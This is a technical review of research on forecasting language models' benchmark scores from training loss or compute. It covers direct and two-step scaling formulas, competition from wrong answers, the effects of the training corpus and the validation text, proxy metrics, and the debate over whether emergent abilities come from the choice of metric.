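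The second curve can also be wrong. A large model's loss is usually lower than that of every small model, so the forecaster has to extend the sigmoid into a region with few or no measurements. A sigmoid is hard to extend if the data cover only its lower part, because many upper halves fit equally well. Bhagia and colleagues limited this problem by adding an artificial data point with perfect accuracy at zero task loss.

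### Forecasting without the loss

Krajewski and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, avoid these problems by leaving out the loss. For models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, they fit

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Guessing already earns some points on multiple-choice tests, so the researchers first rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

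For example, a model that scores 62.5 percent on a test with four options is halfway between chance and perfection, so Q is 0.5 and −log Q is 0.69. If α is 0.2, ten times the compute multiplies −log Q by 0.63, which lowers it to 0.44 and raises Q to 0.65, or a raw score of 73.4 percent. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the formula gives an S-shaped curve with only two constants to fit. Unlike the loss formula, it has no floor, because the researchers assume that unlimited compute would bring a perfect score. They offer another version for benchmarks in which mislabelled or ambiguous questions make a perfect score impossible.

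They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In a comparison with other methods, the direct forecasts missed by 1.5 points on average, while two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 points when the second step used a straight line and 4.7 when it used a sigmoid.

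In a separate breakdown of all twelve benchmarks, the direct method's average error was 2.0 points. Its largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a worked answer. Its error on HumanEval was 1.7 points. These results extend direct forecasting to tests in which the model must write an answer. Task loss is harder to define for such tests because many different answers may be correct.

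Krajewski and colleagues attribute the weakness of the two-step method to compounding errors. On ARC-Challenge, the two-step curve with a sigmoid fitted the smaller models better than one of the direct formulas but extrapolated worse, as one would expect if errors compound. Averaged over benchmarks, though, the two-step curves also fitted the smaller models less well than the direct ones, so some of their disadvantage may come from the poorer fit. The relation between loss and accuracy does not seem to be the cause, since the researchers found it strong for every kind of loss they tried.

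Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy in one step from model size and training tokens, their average error was more than 30 points. The two studies used different benchmarks and fitting procedures, and they extrapolated over very different distances:

| Forecast | Method | Target's compute relative to the largest model in the fit | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
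| Gadre and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Loss, then average error | about 24 times | under 1 point, for the mean of 17 tasks |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7 billion | Task loss, then accuracy | about 80 times | 3.8 points per task |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13 billion | Task loss, then accuracy | about 200 times | 4.2 points per task |
| Krajewski and colleagues, up to 17 billion | Direct from compute | up to 6.7 times | 1.5 points per task |
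| Krajewski and colleagues, up to 17 billion | Loss, then accuracy with a sigmoid | up to 6.7 times | 4.7 points per task |

The direct method has the best record for single tasks when the extrapolation in compute is short. Krajewski and colleagues did not test it on extrapolations as long as those of Bhagia and colleagues. The two-step method did slightly better when Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated to 80 times the compute than when Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to less than 7 times, so how researchers carry out the two steps may matter as much as the number of steps.

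### When training data run short

Forecasting scores from compute requires a fixed training recipe. If developers run out of new text, they can train on the same documents several times or have another model paraphrase them. A repeated token uses as much compute as a new one, but the model generally learns less from it, so two runs with equal compute can end at different losses. In such cases, loss might predict scores better than compute does.

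Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested this idea on models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some runs repeated a fixed set of documents, and others added up to 16 paraphrases of each document in formats such as questions and tables. The researchers then plotted mean accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, against loss on held-out text. For harder benchmarks such as GSM8K and HumanEval, where models this small score close to zero, they plotted task loss instead.

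On both measures, the repeated and paraphrased runs fell on a single curve, regardless of model size. Du and colleagues had earlier found that models of different sizes fell on a single curve of score against loss. Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss is "a sufficient statistic for downstream capability", meaning that the training method gives no information about scores beyond what the loss gives. Their evidence is narrower than that claim, because they tested only small models and two methods that reused documents from one corpus. They also judged the agreement from plots without measuring the scatter.

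A reliable curve from loss to score is useful for forecasting only if the loss is predictable. Qin and colleagues replace D in the loss formula with D + ηD′. Here D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens, and η (not Gadre and colleagues' exponent) is the value of each one relative to a new token. They find that the added value, ηD′, levels off. If it levels off at five times the original corpus, a billion tokens can never be worth more than six billion new ones, however often the model sees them. The limit is lower for larger models and for those that already have more text per parameter.

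When they fitted this law only to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters, its predictions of larger models' loss were typically off by about 8 percent. With the illustrative constants used above for Gadre and colleagues' formula, overestimating a loss of 3 nats by that much would change the predicted error rate by about 4 percentage points. A large mistake in predicting loss can make the final forecast inaccurate even when every model lies on the same curve.

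Researchers can choose a training recipe by measuring the loss, without having to predict it. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) changed how training handles repeated documents, for example by packing them into new sequences on every pass. The changes lowered the best validation loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2.977 to 2.946. The new recipe improved both validation loss and task loss on HellaSwag at all three model sizes Min tried.

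### What successful forecasts have in common

In most of these forecasts, the small models shared the large model's architecture and training data. Bhagia and colleagues trained their ladder of small models on the same data mixture as the target models, and Gadre and colleagues limit their claim that average scores are predictable to models trained on the same data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, their formula still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance level.

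Loss forecasts can also be less accurate when the validation text differs from the training text. Gadre and colleagues trained models on English web pages and found that their formula often made large errors when predicting loss on programming languages. It remained accurate for German, with a maximum error of 7.6 percent in the extrapolated range, although the training text contained little German. They do not yet know how to tell in advance for which kinds of text the loss will be predictable.

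The small models also need to show some ability on the test. Gadre and colleagues kept the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs less than 5 points above chance from their fits, and they warn that forecasts become reliable only beyond a level of compute that varies by task. Because of this selection, the published errors are smaller than a developer should expect on an arbitrary new test. Averaging can still make up for some tasks on which small models do poorly. Gadre and colleagues predicted the mean over all 46 tasks to within 3 percent.

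A test's format can determine whether small models show any ability. Bhagia and colleagues gave models each possible answer in turn and counted the one with the lowest task loss as the model's choice. When the prompt instead listed the options and asked for a letter, models showed no ability until they had several billion parameters. In that format, the ladder models' scores would have provided almost nothing to extrapolate from.

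Noisy scores are also harder to forecast. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on each task varied over the last ten checkpoints of one of their largest ladder models. Their accuracy predictions tended to have larger errors on tasks where the loss varied more, with a correlation of 0.82. They had left two benchmarks out of their main results because the scores were too noisy. A developer can measure this variation on a small model before relying on a forecast for a large one.

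These formulas describe base models. Krajewski and colleagues caution that fine-tuning can change accuracy and may require adding terms to the formulas. Gadre and colleagues do not establish how much pretraining small models for longer helps after post-training.

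## Where the forecasts break down

A model with lower loss can score the same or even lower on a task when the conditions shared by successful forecasts don't hold. One reason is that multiple-choice scores depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the loss on the right answer doesn't measure. Another is that the relation between loss and score varies with both the training text and the text used to measure loss.

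### Competition from wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces, step by step, how multiple-choice accuracy is calculated from a model's probabilities. The model assigns each listed answer a probability as a continuation of the question. Most of the probability may go to text that is not on the list, so the evaluator rescales the listed answers' probabilities to add up to 1. The model earns a point if the right answer has the largest rescaled probability, and nothing otherwise.

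Task loss depends only on the right answer's original probability. Suppose that a small model and a larger one face the same question with four options:

| Answer | Small model's probability | Share | Larger model's probability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.02 | 50% | 0.04 | 40% |
| B | 0.01 | 25% | 0.05 | 50% |
| C | 0.005 | 12.5% | 0.005 | 5% |
| D | 0.005 | 12.5% | 0.005 | 5% |

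The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability, so the task loss on this question falls from 3.91 to 3.22 nats. But answer B's probability has risen even more, and the larger model gets the question wrong. This could happen if the question asked for the capital of Australia. A model that has learned to expect an Australian city will raise the probability of both Canberra and Sydney, and Sydney's may rise more for a while.

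Schaeffer and colleagues tested how often such competition matters, using five families of open models, including Pythia, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how closely the models' scores followed their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90 percent of questions had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer, but only about 40 percent did when it was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed choices. Scoring answers only as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

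The Brier score is smoother than accuracy but does not solve the problem. It adds up the squared differences between the shares and a perfect set of shares, with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, so it avoids accuracy's sudden jump from wrong to right. In the example above, however, it worsens from 0.34 to 0.62, where 0 is perfect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it followed compute no better than the right answer's share did, because it also depends on the wrong answers.

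Even a high probability for the right answer may not determine whether a model answers correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 0.4 to the right answer on a question with four options. The model is right if the other three answers split the remaining 0.6 equally, but wrong if one of them receives all of it. Only a probability above 0.5 guarantees a correct answer.

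Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that averaging over a benchmark does not cancel these effects. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another leaves the task loss unchanged, and it changes the score only if one of the two is close to overtaking the right answer. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of each wrong answer on each question. Right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together as compute grows, which gives the forecaster some regularity to use. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not know whether anyone could extrapolate those probabilities accurately.

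Their correlations describe single questions, while developers usually want to forecast the score on a whole benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues predicted benchmark accuracy from compute to within about 2 points, so average accuracy can be predictable over a moderate range even if accuracy on many individual questions is not. Competition from wrong answers should harm benchmark forecasts most where larger models come to prefer the same wrong answers on many questions at once. It may also explain why Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for MMLU became much worse when they included the wrong answers in the task loss. Wrong answers affect accuracy, but including them makes the loss harder to extrapolate.

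### The training text changes what a loss is worth

Forecasts can also fail at an earlier point, when a developer tries to infer task loss from loss on general text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this relation with a formula that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed the year before:

L_task = E_task + K × (L_val − E_val)^κ

Here L_val is the loss on validation text, E_val and E_task are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus can reach on the validation and task text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Researchers call this formula a loss-to-loss law, and it follows from two scaling laws in compute, C. If the gap between validation loss and E_val shrinks as C^−α and the gap between task loss and E_task shrinks as C^−β, then eliminating C gives the formula with κ = β/α. Halving the validation gap halves the task gap when κ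 is 1, but reduces it by only 29 percent when κ is 0.5.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what moves a model off this curve. They compared models that differed in one respect, such as training corpus or architecture, and checked whether they fell on the same curve. Changing the corpus shifted the curve substantially. Replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference. The tokenizer had a minor effect, and model size, context length and learning rate had almost none.

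Some of their figures show how large the effect of the corpus can be. Each model below had been trained on about 8 billion tokens from either C4 or FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. The validation loss is averaged over five corpora, and the mean task loss over five benchmarks.

| Model | Training text | Validation loss | Mean task loss | Task loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
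| Mamba, 421 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama, 417 million | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba, 421 million | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| Llama, 417 million | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The Mamba models trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu have nearly the same validation loss, but their mean task losses differ by 0.87. Changing the architecture shifts mean task loss by at most 0.16. About two thirds of the gap between the Mamba models comes from MMLU, whose exam questions presumably resemble educational web pages more than the general web. The C4 model had the lower task loss on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. A developer who fitted the curve on C4 models and applied it to a FineWeb-Edu model would therefore overestimate its mean task loss and underestimate its loss on those two tasks.

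These results support comparing losses between models trained on the same corpus. They also fit the results of Qin and colleagues, who repeated and paraphrased documents from one corpus and found that scores followed a single curve against loss. But even modest changes to a corpus can matter, since models trained on the Pile fell on a slightly different curve from models trained on a version of it without duplicate documents.

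Some published models did not fit the curve that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found for their own models, despite having the same corpus and architecture. The researchers suspect weight tying, in which the first and last layers of the network share parameters, but did not test this. They trained only small models with conventional settings, and other work has found that the choice of optimizer can affect ability even when loss is equal.

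A good loss-to-loss fit also does not show whether the model gets any answers right. Mamba's task loss on ARC-Challenge followed the formula even though its accuracy there never rose above chance.

### Changing the validation text

To compare models trained on different corpora, a developer has to measure their losses on the same validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, showed that the choice of validation text can decide which corpus seems better. They reused models and scores that Gadre and colleagues had published, and compared the models trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama, another large text collection.

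On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve of score against loss when the validation text came from C4. When Lourie and colleagues instead measured loss on text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed far better because they scored higher even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when it was measured on code.

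The text used to measure loss can change which model seems more capable for its loss. For example, two hypothetical models get the same score on a test. The first has a loss of 3.0 on web text and 2.4 on code, and the second has 3.1 on web text and 1.6 on code. The model with the higher loss seems more capable for its loss, because it reaches the same score. That is the second model when scores are plotted against web loss, but the first when they are plotted against code loss.

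Any validation text will resemble one training corpus more than another. This is a problem for developers who rank corpora by loss, or by how quickly test scores improve as loss falls. Developers who train two models with equal compute and compare their test scores avoid it.

### How many tasks follow the formula

Gadre and colleagues had forecast average scores accurately but found single tasks much harder. Lourie and colleagues went back to the same 46 tasks and sorted the relation between score and loss into six types:

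| Type of curve | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It rises in a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it |
| Breakthrough | It rises along an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate from the flat part |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
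| Inverse | It gets worse |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent) were predictable. The tasks and corpora were well known, so irregular curves are not limited to obscure or badly designed tests.

The 39 percent figure comes from one collection of models and one way of testing them. Many of those models were small, and a task on which small models can only guess will appear to have no trend, regardless of how larger models perform. The figure also depends on the formula. Lourie and colleagues count a task with an S-shaped curve as irregular, but Bhagia and colleagues routinely fitted such curves and often forecast well with them. A forecaster could therefore succeed on some of the 28 remaining tasks by using another formula or by training larger models for the fit.

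Changing the experimental set-up can move a task from one type to another. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with DataDecide's on the ten tasks that appeared in both. DataDecide is a suite of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025 to study the choice of training data. To put the results on the same axis, Lourie's team measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. The two projects had used different prompts and architectures, and Gadre's version of the test offered fewer possible answers. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in Gadre's models but not in DataDecide's, whose losses covered too narrow a range to show one.

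Ordinary mistakes can have similar effects. Lourie and colleagues left Social IQa out of their analysis because one version of the software that Gadre and colleagues used for testing marked wrong answers as correct. A model could therefore score lower as its social common sense improved.

Lourie and colleagues call forecasts from loss unreliable "under current practice" but think better methods might overcome the difficulties. Until then, they advise researchers to plot each task's data and confirm that a regular relation exists before extrapolating it.

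### Replacing accuracy with loss on the answers

The most common fix is to score models by task loss from the start, which leaves the wrong answers out of the score. DataDecide provides a way to test this fix. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on each of 25 corpora, so researchers can check whether small models rank the corpora in the same order as models with 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of corpora that the small models put in the right order. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right.

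According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), Magnusson and colleagues found that likelihood-based scores, a group that includes task loss, could predict the ranking of the large models with 0.01 percent of the compute needed to train one of them.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) offers an explanation for why some scores work better than others. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by its average. If models score between 30 and 33 percent and a typical model's score fluctuates by half a point between checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is 6. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while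 neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with task loss in bits per byte. Decision accuracy improved on 90 percent of benchmarks when models with 150 million parameters had to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. The error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model fell on 73 percent of them. Their results for six benchmarks show both the gains and the exceptions:

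| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, task loss | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 59.7% | 61.7% | 7.6% | 27.8% |
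| Jeopardy (quiz clues) | 82.0% | 83.0% | 3.5% | 18.6% |

Switching to task loss improved forecasts most on benchmarks where small models can solve almost nothing. On the two mathematics benchmarks, ranking corpora by how many questions the small models answered correctly was no better than chance. But on SQuAD and Jeopardy, where the usual score was already fairly easy to forecast, switching to task loss made the forecasts much worse.

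Heineman and colleagues compare small and large models on the same measure, so the 90 percent for Minerva MATH means that the small models' task loss predicted the order of the large models' task loss. It does not directly show which large model would solve the most problems. To learn that, a developer still has to convert task loss into accuracy, which also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues' ranking is stronger evidence here because they ranked the large models by accuracy.

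Heineman and colleagues reduced noise by averaging each model's task loss over its last few checkpoints, which further raised decision accuracy for the mean of all 30 benchmarks, from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. Dropping the noisier MMLU subjects also helped. The 16 subjects kept had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full set of 57 and improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points.

Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of badly written questions. Earlier reviewers had found errors in at least 5 percent of the questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects. Ten of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but about seven would be expected by chance, so the link is weak.

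### Giving every model the same preparation

A base model's score depends partly on its familiarity with a test's subject and format. A model trained on many school mathematics problems with worked answers may outscore a model that predicts text better but has rarely seen such problems. Loss on general text would hardly reflect this difference in training. One remedy, known as train-before-test, is to fine-tune every model on the same examples of a task before comparing their scores. The scores then show how well each model can do after equal preparation.

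*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes earlier findings that models' rankings often differed between closely related tasks, and that fine-tuning on task examples brought the rankings into line. The paper's own method uses reinforcement learning at test time instead of fine-tuning examples, so it also works for benchmarks without a training set. Before this preparation, models ranked very differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems. Afterwards the two rankings agreed much more closely. On one reasoning benchmark, the method was also more stable than fine-tuning.

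If two mathematics tests rank models differently, loss cannot predict both rankings. Fine-tuning the models before testing can remove the disagreement, which gives any single number a better chance, but it also changes what is being forecast. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model anyway will care about its score after fine-tuning, while someone who wants to use a base model as it is will still care how familiar it already is with the task.

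### Predictors that see more than the mean

Averaging the loss over all tokens discards information that might help a forecast. Suppose two models are tested on the same two tokens. The first model has a loss of 1 nat on each token, and the second has losses of 0.1 and 1.9 nats. Their mean loss is the same, but the first model gives each correct token a probability of 0.37, while the second gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.15. If a test depends on tokens like the first and not the second, the second model will do better.

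In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict a language model's test scores later in training. Its inputs are the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text, the model's test scores so far, and the amount of further training planned. NeuNeu learns how these inputs relate to later scores from 144 DataDecide runs and 66 tasks, so nobody has to assume that the relation follows a straight line or a sigmoid.

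NeuNeu predicted the rest of new training runs from the first 20 percent of each. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted separately to each task, although the sigmoid had the advantage of using the true later loss. NeuNeu also correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the sigmoid. It remained more accurate on unseen model families, where the sigmoid's error was about four times as large as on familiar ones.

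A version of the network that saw only past test scores, and no loss of any kind, achieved about 90 percent of this improvement. By that estimate, adding the individual token probabilities reduced the average error by only about 0.16 points. A third version, given past scores and the mean token probability, did no better than the one given scores alone. So once a forecaster knows a model's past scores, the average token probability over general text may add nothing, while the individual probabilities add a little.

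NeuNeu needs data from the early part of a training run to predict that run's outcome, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but is less suited to deciding whether to begin one. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, and they note that tasks with written answers may behave differently.

### Predicting the steps of a solution

Patel and colleagues also score a model's predictions, but they change both the text and the statistic. They give the model a problem and a worked solution, and record how well it predicts each token of the solution. A model that cannot yet solve the problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, so a single pass through the text is enough.

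For every token, they calculate ten measures, including the ordinary loss, whether the token was among the model's five most likely choices, and how uncertain the model was. They average each measure in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens, which produces 80 statistics for each model and task. In their main experiment, they use these statistics to rank 18 reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge.

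The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Rankings based on loss on a sample of web text had a correlation of only 0.36. Three open-weight models wrote the solutions used in this experiment, although the paper calls them expert-written, and the researchers did not remove solutions with wrong answers.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.81 drew on known benchmark scores and the figure for loss on web text did not. Patel and colleagues trained a ranking program on all 80 statistics and on the models' scores on four of the benchmarks, then tested it on the other two. The best single statistic chosen in this way reached 0.54, and a combination of three reached 0.78. In each trial, about 11 of the 18 models appeared in both training and testing. A program that had only learned which of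 those models were strong at reasoning could have done fairly well on the new benchmarks, so some of the 0.81 may reflect general differences between models it had already seen.

All 18 models had also been post-trained, using six different recipes. Post-training can greatly change a model's reasoning ability without improving its prediction of web pages. The figure of 0.36 therefore shows that web loss is a poor way to choose among finished reasoning models from different developers. It is not evidence about base models trained on the same data, where the case for using loss as a proxy is strongest.

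Patel and colleagues' other experiments concern pretraining. Their best statistic for comparing DataDecide's 25 corpora was the share of tokens that were among the model's five most likely choices, with more weight on common tokens. It put more than 85 percent of pairs in the right order using about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Ranking the corpora by small models' test scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do equally well. A different statistic did best in the experiment with reasoning models, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that no single statistic works best everywhere. A developer with a new task would have to choose one without knowing the outcome.

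They also used early checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to forecast its final scores on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 points with their statistics and 5.9 with loss on web text. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.3 points with their statistics and 9.4 with loss. But loss gave the better forecast on three benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, where the error was 4.9 points with their statistics and 0.1 with loss.

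## Smooth loss and abrupt gains in ability

A developer can extrapolate a test score only once it has started to rise. On some tests, scores stay at chance across a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps reflect a sudden change in the models or result from how the tests are scored.

### Abilities that appear at scale

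In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They say this means nobody could have forecast the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against training compute, the curve stays near chance up to some critical point and then rises well above chance.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples from published results. On a set of two- and three-digit arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing at about 10 billion parameters but clearly beat chance at 70 to 280 billion. Two members of the team also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collaborative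 test suite, by hand and listed 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly.

A model's failure on a task can be a poor reason to abandon next-token prediction as a training objective, because a larger model trained in much the same way may succeed. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell which meaning a word has in a given sentence. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on it when shown a single example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and the same general approach as GPT-3, later beat chance.

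The size at which an ability appears varies between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model did not, though both were bigger and trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues think better training data may be part of the reason. They also plotted MMLU scores against perplexity on Wikipedia text instead of compute. The curves for Gopher and Chinchilla had much the same shape either way, because perplexity and compute were closely correlated in those models.

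### Task loss falls while scores stay at chance

A flat score could mean that the smaller models were learning nothing about a task, or that they were improving in ways the score did not measure. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues checked this for LaMDA on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. Three required a written answer, such as unscrambling a word, and three were multiple-choice. Models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to chance on all six tasks, but their loss on every task fell as model size increased. On the tasks with written answers, the loss curve also changed slope at about the size where scores began to rise sharply.

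On the multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong answers fell together with the loss on the right ones, even after the researchers rescaled the options' probabilities to add up to 1. They attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The falling loss on the right answers therefore may not mean that the ability was growing all along on these tasks.

Loss on a task can fall without any gain in accuracy. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.99 to one option in a two-option question and 0.01 to the other, without regard to the question. The right answer gets 0.01 half the time, so the average loss on right answers is 2.31 nats. A larger model that assigns 0.5 to each option has a loss of 0.69 nats. Its loss is more than two thirds lower because it is not overconfident, but neither model does better than chance.

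In the LaMDA results, scores rose substantially when the losses on right and wrong answers eventually moved apart. Wei and colleagues conclude that task loss shows some progress that the scores don't, but that it doesn't explain the jumps or make it possible to predict where they will occur.

### How exact match can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a model's predictions can improve smoothly while the researcher's choice of metric makes the improvement look abrupt.

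Their main example is exact match, the case that Gadre and colleagues borrowed to motivate their error formula. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is the per-token probability raised to the power of the answer's length. For an answer of ten tokens, the figures are:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token, in nats | Expected number of wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
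|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

For a ten-token answer with independent errors, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five expected errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes one and a half errors and adds 49 points. A researcher who counted wrong tokens would see steady progress.

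Small test sets make gains look more abrupt than they are. A model in the top row of the table has a true score of 0.1 percent, but on a test of 100 questions it has a 91 percent chance of getting every question wrong and scoring zero. Gaps between model sizes also make gains look more abrupt. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI offered four models in the GPT-3 family, and the two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual rise between those sizes would look like a sudden jump.

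Multiple-choice accuracy has its own jump on each question, at the point where the right option overtakes the others.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A model with a per-token probability of 0.80 could get up to 80 percent of answers entirely right if all its errors fell on the same few answers. The more errors cluster this way, the less exact match exaggerates the jump.

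### Tests of the argument

The researchers first tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same outputs in two ways. Exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump for longer answers. Token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, improved smoothly with model size. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

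For BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published scores. Of the suite's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92 percent of cases. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers use each metric, since a metric that scores most tasks will also score most of the emergent ones. Schaeffer and colleagues add that a suite this large will produce some apparent jumps by chance. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, or about 88,000 combinations, though the paper puts the number near a million.

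The researchers also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. In one family of networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Another family classified handwritten characters with steadily rising accuracy, but its scores jumped when the networks earned a point only for getting every character in a set right. These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create an apparent emergent ability, but not that one created any particular jump in a language model.

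Wei and colleagues had already tested measures that give partial credit. For three tasks with written answers, they compared exact match with BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference text, and with BLEURT, and the jumps remained under all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are abrupt measures too. BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four tokens, so an answer with no matching run of four scores zero however many single tokens are right. In their simulations, small increases in the error rate per token made both scores drop sharply. They did not simulate BLEURT, so that part of Wei's evidence stands.

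### When the whole answer has to be right

A jump in exact match is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an abrupt change inside the models. But exact match may still be the right measure. Someone who needs an invoice total can't use a number with one wrong digit, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If the probability of getting each token right rises only from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of ten-token answers that are entirely right rises from 11 to 60 percent, which makes the model useful to such users in a way it wasn't before.

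The argument also helps with forecasting if its assumptions hold. To get half of all ten-token answers entirely right, a model needs a per-token probability of 0.933, and a developer who can forecast that probability can estimate when the score will rise sharply. For longer answers or correlated errors, small mistakes in the forecast matter much more.

The scoring rule is a less convincing explanation for jumps in multiple-choice benchmarks. A single question does switch from wrong to right all at once, but MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. If the right option overtook the others at a different model size for each question, the average score would rise smoothly. An abrupt rise in the average therefore requires many questions to switch at around the same size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

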